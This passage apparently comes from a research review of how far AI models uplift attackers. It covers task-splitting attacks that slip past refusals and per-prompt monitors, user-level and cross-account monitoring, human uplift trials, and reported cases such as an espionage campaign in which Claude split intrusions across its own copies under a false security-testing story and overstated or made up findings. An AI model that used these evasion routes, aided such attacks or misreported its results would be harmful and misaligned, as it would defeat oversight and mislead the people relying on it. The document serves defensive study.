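### How much of the gain is uplift?

GPT-5's rise from 1% to 51% overstates the uplift as the paper defines it. The 1% is GPT-5's score when asked directly, with refusals counted as zero, whereas guessing among four options would score about 25%. Brown and colleagues describe the weak model as close to random guessing. If it scores 25%, the uplift from GPT-5 is 20 to 26 points, about half of that rise. Measured against the 28% to 33% that Qwen2.5-7B reached by splitting the questions itself, the uplift is 12 to 23 points.

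Guessing inflates the attacker's score too. If an attacker knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

s + (1 − s)/4.

A score of 45% to 51% then corresponds to knowing 27% to 34% of the answers.

The baseline is low partly because of how the questions were selected. A model that guessed every time would fail at least four of five runs on 63% of questions, so some questions passed the third rule because the weak models were unlucky. More importantly, the rule removes questions that Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B can answer, which is little evidence of what a better open-weight model knows.

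Brown and colleagues tested this by replacing the small model with each of four larger open-weight models. The larger model split each question, this time into six parts, and chose the answers.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

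The large gains for Llama and Kimi are misleading because both models refused some of the questions when asked directly. Attackers can remove refusals from an open-weight model with modest further training, so the two models' true baselines are probably higher. GPT-5 added 10 points with one of the two Qwen models and nothing with the other, with margins of error of five or six points. Gemini added 20 points with the first and 12 with the second.

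Both of these Qwen models also did better alone than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help. On this test, an attacker who started with Qwen2.5-7B would have gained more by downloading a bigger model than by splitting questions for GPT-5. Brown and colleagues call the uplift for larger models "still significant", which is true for Gemini but not for Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.

The first selection rule makes this outcome almost inevitable. The test includes only questions that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, both answered in line with the key. This excludes questions that only the best closed models can answer, which are the questions where a closed model would add the most. Measuring that uplift would require questions that the best open-weight models get wrong.

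It would also require another source of correct answers. Agreement among three models is a reasonable sign that a question has a clear answer, but models trained on similar text can share a mistake, and the answer key would then mark the right answer wrong. The high correlation with biology ability shows that the key is not random, but it doesn't rule out shared errors, because better models may make the same ones.

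The test also has only 50 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about seven percentage points. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable because every attack faces the same questions. Splitting gained less on the 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with, but 15 questions are too few to give a precise figure.

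Brown and colleagues argue that the method would still be relevant if open-weight models were as good as closed ones. An attacker with an identical copy of a model may gain from using the developer's version if it runs a hundred times faster or comes with better tools. This is plausible for long tasks, where speed allows more attempts and more steps, but a multiple-choice test would not measure the gain.

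### Tasks that agents have to carry out

Tests of agents avoid some of these problems because an agent can't complete a multi-step task by guessing a letter. In DeCompBench, the set of 253 simulated office tasks by Kothamasu and colleagues, an agent succeeds only if it makes every change the task requires in the company's systems. Fixed rules decide about three quarters of the checks for these changes. A language model helps with the rest, and it agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 150.

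To prepare each task for splitting, the researchers drew it as a graph of abstract steps, with links showing which steps needed the results of others. GPT-4o then split the task up. The agents kept no memory between parts, so they could continue only from the changes they had already made to the systems.

Kothamasu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals as a weak baseline. It accepted all 253 whole tasks but completed none. Six of the seven main agents completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, so their uplift by Brown and colleagues' formula is 43 to 68 percentage points, without correcting for guessing.

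That baseline is again a small, old model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model among the seven agents, completed 53% of the split tasks. The best closed model, GPT-5-mini, completed 68%, so an attacker who already had GLM-5.3 would gain about 15 percentage points by using GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than GLM-5.3. As with the biology questions, most of the uplift disappears when the attacker has a good open-weight model.

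Unlike the exam questions, the agent tasks seem to become easier when split, even apart from the drop in refusals. The evidence comes from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent that refused least. It refused 24% of the whole tasks and completed 16%, which is 21% of those it did not refuse. When the tasks were split, it refused 2% and completed 32%, or 33% of those it did not refuse. If the refused tasks were about as hard as the others, the drop in refusals explains only about five of the 16 percentage points it gained.

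The remaining 11 points probably come from the plan. An agent given a task in parts does not have to work out the steps or their order, because GPT-4o has already done so. Exam questions need little planning, which may be why splitting them did not help models that were willing to answer. These results do not measure how well a weak model would write the plan.

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, an existing set of 365 harmful tasks that comes in whole and split versions. The results show how much the choice of tasks matters.

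| Agent | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, split | DeCompBench, whole | DeCompBench, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 49% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 45% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30% | 51% | 16% | 32% |

On MT-AgentRisk, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only about half of the whole tasks and completed about a third, so splitting added only 13 to 16 points to the completion rate. On DeCompBench, they refused about nine in ten whole tasks and completed none, and splitting added 68 points. The agents were equally vulnerable on both tests, but splitting had more room to raise the completion rate on DeCompBench.

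### Advice on fraud and cybercrime

Much real misuse requires neither expert knowledge of biology nor an agent. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, researchers at AISI tested whether models give useful advice on romance scams, impersonating company executives and identity theft. With police and policy experts, they divided each crime into six stages, from planning to expanding the operation, and wrote two questions for each stage, so a model received 12 questions in a row. They also wrote versions of the questions that reflected different levels of technical skill in the criminal.

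The team put 1,674 such series to 14 models and got 20,088 replies. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 6 on two measures. "Actionability" measures whether a criminal could use the reply as it stands, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for material ready to use. "Information access" measures how far the reply goes beyond what a web search would give.

Most replies were of little use, with 88.5% scoring 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5% scoring 1 or 2 on information access. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more on actionability, compared with 22.5% of replies from two models without safety training.

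Half of the question sets stated a criminal purpose and half gave an innocent one, such as research or education. The innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The effect was largest for identity theft, which involved the most technical questions. Actionability there rose from 1.17 to 1.89, still below the level of generic information.

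Both versions split the fraud into the same 12 questions, so the comparison measures the effect of hiding the purpose. The AISI team describes the result as an effect of splitting, but no version asked for the whole fraud at once, so the experiment cannot measure how much splitting contributed.

Several design choices probably kept the scores low. The questions were fixed in advance, so the simulated criminal could not follow up on a promising answer or correct a poor one. The team tried only simple jailbreaks, which made no measurable difference. Experts estimated what a web search would provide instead of running the searches. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models gave more help when they reasoned for longer, so newer models that reason for longer still might score higher.

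In all three sets of tests, models gave more help when a request did not reveal its harmful purpose. How much the strong models added depended on the difficulty of the task. In the fraud tests, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on actionability, averaging 3.26 under innocent wording, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Based on these results, a criminal who already has the small model has no reason to coax answers out of a stronger one. In DeCompBench, another uncensored version of the same small model completed none of the tasks, while the stronger agents completed about half or more once the tasks were split.

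### What a monitor can see

If each part of a split task looks harmless, a filter that reads one prompt at a time has little evidence of misuse. Brown and colleagues measured how well such a filter performs using the AUC (area under the curve), a standard score for detectors. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

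Llama Guard 3 8B, an open-weight safety filter, scored 0.60 on the split biology questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After further training on a fifth of the examples, it scored 0.76 and 0.89. The test was hard because the harmless prompts were parts of WMDP questions, so their subjects were similar to those of the harmful prompts. It would be much easier to tell the harmful prompts from ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, but a real service has far more ordinary requests to check.

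User-level monitoring gives the detector more evidence by judging a person's requests together. Brown and colleagues simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. For each user, their monitor selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts, and a language model assessed them together. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a model that can recognize how the prompts are related.

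An AUC of 0.86 still leaves many false alarms. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the users it flagged were harmful. That was still far better than judging prompts one at a time, where only 0.3% of flags were correct when one prompt in 1,000 was harmful.

In practice, the share of flagged users who are planning harm would probably be lower, because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 users are planning harm, and a monitor catches nine while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The monitor would then flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine. The developer could review the flagged users by hand or limit what they can do, but it could hardly ban them all.

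Monitors perform better when they have access to an agent's actions as well as the user's requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless counterparts, using a language model to simulate both the agent and its tools. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95.

But the flags often came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent completed the overall goal, a span of about ten messages in a typical split task. Flagging earlier interrupts work that may be innocent, and flagging later can't recover data the agent has already sent away. All of their monitors did poorly by this standard.

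User-level monitoring also relies on the developer knowing which requests come from the same user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring becomes weaker when a service cannot link requests to one actor.

Developers can partly counter task splitting by looking for related activity across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this on hard security puzzles in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the puzzles alone but 37% to 40% when it directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, so splitting the tasks provided uplift. The researchers then hid these attacks among harmless conversations.

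With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, a monitor that compared accounts caught 81% to 87% of the attacks. At 100 to one, it caught 66% while wrongly blocking about 1.5% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same ratio and rate of false alarms. The advantage of comparing accounts shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

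## Do people who work with models for hours or weeks outdo the models alone?

In most experiments so far, a program resent the request, ran for longer or worked through the parts of a split task. A real attacker is a person, who might notice what the program misses or might hinder it. If people make good use of time, retries and a choice of models, they should score higher with a model than the model does alone.

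To test this, a trial needs all three of the conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, including the model working alone.

### Novices against their own models

Zhang and colleagues included all three conditions in their trial of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks involving programming, usually one each. People with AI access could switch freely between several mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 90 minutes for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

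Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The models working alone answered each written question once, with no chance to revise. Even so, they matched or beat the novices who used them on three of the four tests below.

| Test | Time limit per question for novices | Novices with models | Models alone |
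|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 4 hours | 27.8% | 10.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 1.5 hours | 42.2% | 60.5% |

Humanity's Last Exam provides only thin evidence that novices working with models outdo the models alone. The novices scored 27.8%, or five right answers out of 18, while the best single model scored 21.1%, or about four. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on that test early because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online.

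Novices with models also beat the models' average on the 13-hour task, a six-part virology design problem. However, two of the four models tested refused most or all of it, and each refusal counted as zero. The instructions given to the novices also left out a required section, so the researchers graded the novices on fewer criteria in one part.

The shortfalls of 24 percentage points on the molecular biology test and 18 on LAB-Bench are harder to explain away. But they come from only ten people, and the paper does not make clear whether the models' scores on these two tests are averages or the best model's scores. If they are the best model's, some of the gap may be because novices chose weaker models.

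On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison partly reflects the novices' extra time.

### How a person can lower a model's score

Suppose a birdwatcher asks a chatbot to identify birds from recordings. Let m be the chance that the chatbot's answer is right, a the chance that the birdwatcher accepts a right answer, and c the chance that they replace a wrong answer with the right one. The birdwatcher then names the right bird with probability

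m·a + (1 − m)·c.

A birdwatcher might accept 90% of a chatbot's right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right half of the time, the birdwatcher would be right 55% of the time, five percentage points more than the chatbot alone. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the birdwatcher would be right 83% of the time, seven points less than the chatbot. They would do equally well if the chatbot were right two thirds of the time. The birdwatcher's skill is the same in each case, but a better chatbot leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

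The results in the table fit this pattern. Novices working with models did better than the models alone on the test where the models scored 11%, equally well where they scored 41%, and worse where they scored 49% and 60%. Four tests, one of which had leaked questions, are not enough to establish the pattern. But if it holds, unskilled users will fall further short of what newer models can do alone than they did with the models of 2025.

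By the same formula, if the novices never corrected a wrong answer, their 25.3% on the molecular biology test means that they used only about half of the right answers available from the models (0.253 / 0.492). If they did correct some, they used even fewer of the right ones.

To benefit from a model's correct answer, a person has to ask for it, recognise it, combine it with other answers and, outside a written test, carry it out. They can fail at any of these steps, and more time helps with some much more than with others.

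### Asking the right question

Pasting a whole test question into a chatbot gives the model the same chance to answer it as an evaluator would, but someone who paraphrases the question, or asks only about the part they find confusing, may leave out something the model needs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their participants did not get the best the models could offer. About 80% of those with AI access had asked a model directly for the answer to a key question, which suggests that about 20% had not.

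Time helps when the obstacle is a refusal, because the person can see it and try again. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial of 157 people, half of whom had access to 2025 models. Half of those with access met refusals while working on security challenges. The refusals slowed them down, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-ups.

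In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. More participants probably had difficulty than this suggests, because the figure depends on what they chose to write about their work. The figure is also imprecise because the researchers labeled the comments with a language model, which found signs of AI refusals in the comments of 22% of participants who had no AI access.

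An expert's plan removes most of the difficulty of knowing what to ask. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. They divided eight hacking tasks into steps, and experts checked that each step was feasible. The models rarely refused the individual steps, and most of them wrote functionally complete code. In a trial with 38 novices and 101 attempts, participants with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

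A gain of about one step is small for people who had a sound plan and, in most cases, complete code. Evidently, something besides writing the code also held them back. The gain also does not show how well a novice would do without the plan, since someone who has to work out the steps alone may ask for the wrong code.

Che and colleagues found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly in one round have often been unlucky and tend to do better in the next, whatever help they get.

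### Recognising a good answer

Written biology questions have no built-in way to check an answer, and the novices judged their own answers poorly. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI access were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35% of the time. The models therefore improved the novices' judgement, but it was still unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess every half hour. On most tests, the scores of people with models rose over time, while those of people without models barely changed. The first guess therefore understated what a novice could achieve with a model. But the extra time mostly narrowed the gap between the novices' scores and the models' own, without taking the novices past the models. On the 13-hour virology task, the scores of people with models fell slightly.

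Participants could stop once they were no longer making progress, so the limits of 90 minutes or more did not always apply. The trial also did not randomly assign people to short and long sessions. It cannot show how much the same person would have gained from another few hours.

The trial also did not compare people who had one model with people who had several, so it cannot isolate the effect of switching between models. Its other results suggest why switching may have added little. About 83% of participants with AI access tried to verify what the models told them, but 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Over many questions, someone who picks at random between two models' answers will get the average of their scores. To beat the better model, they need some way to tell which answer is right when the models disagree.

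Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to under-reliance, where people overruled or ignored a model that was more accurate than they were. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and it could have arisen because people defer more readily when an answer is clear and correct. Someone who always defers can also only match the model's score. To outscore it, a person has to recognize and reject its mistakes, which requires knowledge that a novice lacks.

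Skilled users seem to be better at recognising a model's errors, as Anthropic observed with Mythos 5.1. More time would help a novice recognise them only if the novice spent it learning the subject or testing the answers.

### Combining the parts

The security challenges in the RAND trial included three attack chains, in which each stage builds on the one before. Participants had eight hours. Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

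Aguirre and colleagues found that AI access helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift because the AI seemed to give people enough basic knowledge and motivation to get started without improving every later stage equally. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds.

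This is roughly what one would expect if the models could explain individual stages but left the user to connect them. A person following a chain has to remember what an earlier stage revealed, notice that it matters now, and tell the chatbot about it. Eight hours gives them time to make that connection, but they may not know there is one to make. The later stages may also have been harder for the models, and the trial did not separate this from the users' difficulties.

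The virology design task supports the same conclusion. Novices with models averaged 53.4% on its six parts, and novices without them averaged 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. Novices who already had the main source had little need for a model's help in finding sources.

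### Carrying out the work

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). To test whether such knowledge would help beginners in a laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Rodriguez and colleagues later re-examined the transcripts from this trial.

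Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no laboratory instruction or protocols. The AI group could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with safety classifiers switched off, so refusals should have mattered less than in the RAND trial.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. There was no model-only condition, because a chatbot cannot do laboratory work. The trial can therefore show whether access to the models improved people's laboratory work, but not whether people outdid the models.

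Time made a large difference to practical skills in both groups. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by about day 31, and half of the internet group by about day 45. Most of these people would have counted as failures if the trial had ended after four weeks. Participants get feedback from this kind of practice because they can see whether the cells have died, and they can start again with new ones.

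AI access seems to have helped mainly by saving some of that effort. People in the AI group who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the internet group. For the warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, the medians were five and eight. For each of the other three tasks, including one outside the core sequence, the median was two attempts in both groups.

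The effect on final success was less clear. In the AI group, 68.8% eventually succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But excluding dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks at once.

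In DNA assembly, fluent but wrong advice from a model can waste a beginner's time. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but it was no quicker to request the correct ones. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Laboratory tests would show that something had gone wrong, but only after the beginners had done the work.

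Some skills are also hard to learn from written advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, while a chatbot has to describe them in words. Participants could photograph their work and ask a model about it, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, compares the two biology trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work, and may also depend on the user's expertise. The models are unlikely to explain the difference between the trials, since both used mid-2025 models from the same three companies. Scoring may explain some of it. In the written trial, novices got credit for each correct answer, while in the laboratory trial, failing one task meant failing the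 whole sequence.

### No effect, or too few people?

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that AI access made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% amounts to one person. If two more people in the AI group had completed the three tasks, that group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large. But because so few people succeeded in either group, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

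The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the novices' chances of success by three quarters or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead can reappear in later steps.

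Active Site, which ran the trial, explains the low completion rate in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a product of the success rates on the three tasks. If success on each had been independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were higher, partly because people had to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus task. A few capable people probably also tended to succeed at every task, in which case the average participant is a poor guide to what the best ones can do.

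Che and colleagues' trial had a similar problem. They found a significant gain in their main analysis, which used all 101 attempts. In a second analysis, they treated the eight tasks as the units and estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with AI code would outperform a random one without it. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference.

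The two analyses are compatible. Both favour the AI group, and eight tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The AI group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If each task were equally likely to favour either group, a result at least this strong would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. This supports a modest benefit on these tasks but is weaker evidence that the benefit would extend to others.

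Smaller trials are even less informative. With five people per group, four successes in one group and one in the other would not be a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer or were short. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was designed to measure practical skills because earlier studies had mostly tested written plans.

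Even a larger trial would leave some uncertainty, because trials differ from real misuse in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not make them obtain materials, which makes success easier than it would be for an attacker. They also barred participants from studying outside the sessions or asking anyone for help, which makes success harder. One of the researchers writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

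### Did the heaviest users do better?

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of tokens people used per session and their success at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person.

This is weak evidence that persistence doesn't help, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask questions. Even if extra questions raise everyone's chance of success, heavy users could seem to have gained nothing if they started with the least skill, because that disadvantage could cancel out the benefit of asking.

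The bias could also run the other way, because a diligent participant may both ask more questions and take more care in the laboratory, which would make the questions look more useful than they were. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to different amounts of AI use could separate these explanations.

The estimate is also too imprecise to show whether heavier use lowered the odds of success, had no effect or raised them substantially. The odds were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 2.73.

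Tokens are a poor measure of persistence, because someone who asks one precise question after each failed attempt uses few of them, while someone who keeps asking for long explanations may never enter the laboratory. Even the heaviest user's total for eight weeks was below AISI's low cap of 2.5 million tokens for an AI agent on a single security task. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an agent's total includes all the text it rereads, but they suggest that people working through a chat window use far fewer tokens than the budgets at which agents have made their largest gains.

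The trial offers some hints about whether people learned to use the models better. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Prior experience with AI did not predict success either, though that estimate was equally imprecise. These results don't measure skill at using a model, which may have improved even as people's opinion of the models fell.

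### Leaving the persistence to an agent

RAND later gave the challenges from its security trial to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

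The human participants spent up to eight hours with 2025 chatbots and rarely solved the harder challenges. On these tasks, an agent with almost no human help did far better than people who persisted with a chatbot. An agent takes over most of the steps where the novices struggled. It chooses what to try next, checks whether a command has worked, keeps track of what it found earlier and carries out the next stage.

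The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the agent's tools and how much from the newer models, because both changed at once. A 2025 model might have done much better as an agent than as a chatbot, and people with a 2026 chatbot might have done much better than the original participants. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target system, so at least one run had a head start. That could have reduced the time and cost, but it also shows that one model can continue another's work without a person to connect them.

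The people running these agents still had to choose the goal, install the software and notice when the agent had stalled. None of that takes security expertise, though someone who has it might direct the agent better. The RAND trial included people with technical backgrounds, some in cybersecurity, but gave them chatbots, not agents. METR's pilot used a recent model, Fable 5, but did not measure what the model could do alone.

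Biology has the same gap, because the participants in both biology trials were novices, who are the least likely to correct a model's mistakes. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now, because these will be substantially harder to design and run. By the same arithmetic as in the birdwatcher example, an expert who accepts 98% of a model's right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones would raise a score of 90% to about 93%, cutting errors by nearly a third.

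## Do documented attackers work this way?

Many of the attackers described in reports from AI developers and governments split up their work, retried after failures and used several models. They chose these methods themselves, whereas in the experiments researchers decided how the attacker would behave. The reports are much weaker evidence of uplift than the experiments, because nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved without the models.

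### A hacking campaign run mostly by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how people and models divided the work. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful succeeded.

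The attackers built a system in which Claude divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to other copies of itself. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Because they used both task splitting and a false story, the case can't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the time was about 4%, so the 10% to 20% of the work that Anthropic credits to people depends on how it counts effort. That percentage is also a poor measure of how much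 people's decisions mattered.

The model's findings were often overstated and sometimes made up. They included stolen passwords that did not work and important discoveries that turned out to be public information, so the attackers had to check everything. Testing a password is easy, but recognising that a supposed secret is public takes some knowledge of the subject.

This group was well funded and relied mostly on existing open-source tools, so it could presumably have attacked the same organisations without AI, given more staff or time. AI mainly gave it extra labour and speed. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks, but a campaign by experienced professionals does not test that claim. The report names no victims and gives none of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account.

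### Did the attackers split tasks to avoid refusals?

A case from Iran resembles the task-splitting experiments more closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes someone building software to spy on Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the projects into ordinary-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

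In the tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, most agents likewise refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, and far fewer when the tasks were split. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so its case supports the finding that splitting reduces refusals but doesn't show by how much.

A group developing guided weapons in Yemen also spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group already had weapons hardware and knew how to work with it, which probably helped it divide the project into useful parts.

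In other cases, the work already consists of separate tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) includes deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases. Brown and colleagues treat such a scheme as a decomposition attack. The applicants sought remote jobs under false identities and used language models for cover letters, interview answers and other steps.

But honest applicants also write the letter first and prepare for the interview later. The case shows that a filter checking requests one at a time would have no reason to block any of them, but it doesn't show that the applicants divided the task to get around a refusal.

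Brown and colleagues also say that the applicants gained uplift as their formula defines it, but nobody measured either of the success rates the formula compares. A weak model can write a passable cover letter, so a strong one may have added little to a single application. It may have helped more in technical interviews, or by letting one person apply for many jobs at once.

### Ordinary questions before a crime

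Brown and colleagues' other real-world example is weaker still. In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He asked it about explosives and ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

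Brown and colleagues present this as a case of someone splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The reported questions do not show that he had a larger request to split, or that a model had refused one. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*.

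He was also a Green Beret, a member of the US Army's Special Forces, who had served twice in Afghanistan. He could probably have found the same answers with a search engine, and if so, the uplift was close to zero. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, but the limited harm doesn't show how much the chatbot helped, because his notes described the explosion as a stunt meant to wake the country up. The evidence shows only that he used a chatbot while planning a crime.

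### Retrying with and without a quick check

The clearest example of retrying comes from an AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning to train its own model. Anthropic found that the laboratory had sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. The vast majority failed. The laboratory then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A low average success rate gave little protection here, because the laboratory needed only a few successful techniques that it could reuse.

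Another group, whose members spoke Chinese and included two undergraduates, had agents search for unknown flaws in security products. The agents proposed a flaw, tested it on the group's own copy of the product and kept revising until something worked. One of these loops produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Retries should help most on tasks like this one, which can be reset after a failed attempt.

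The weapons group in Yemen got slower feedback. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. They were persistent, but a failed launch does not by itself show which part was at fault. The group had also built a simulator that could run without Claude. That would make further attempts easier, but they would be only as useful as the simulation was accurate. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

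Persistence also failed in some cases. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and none worked.

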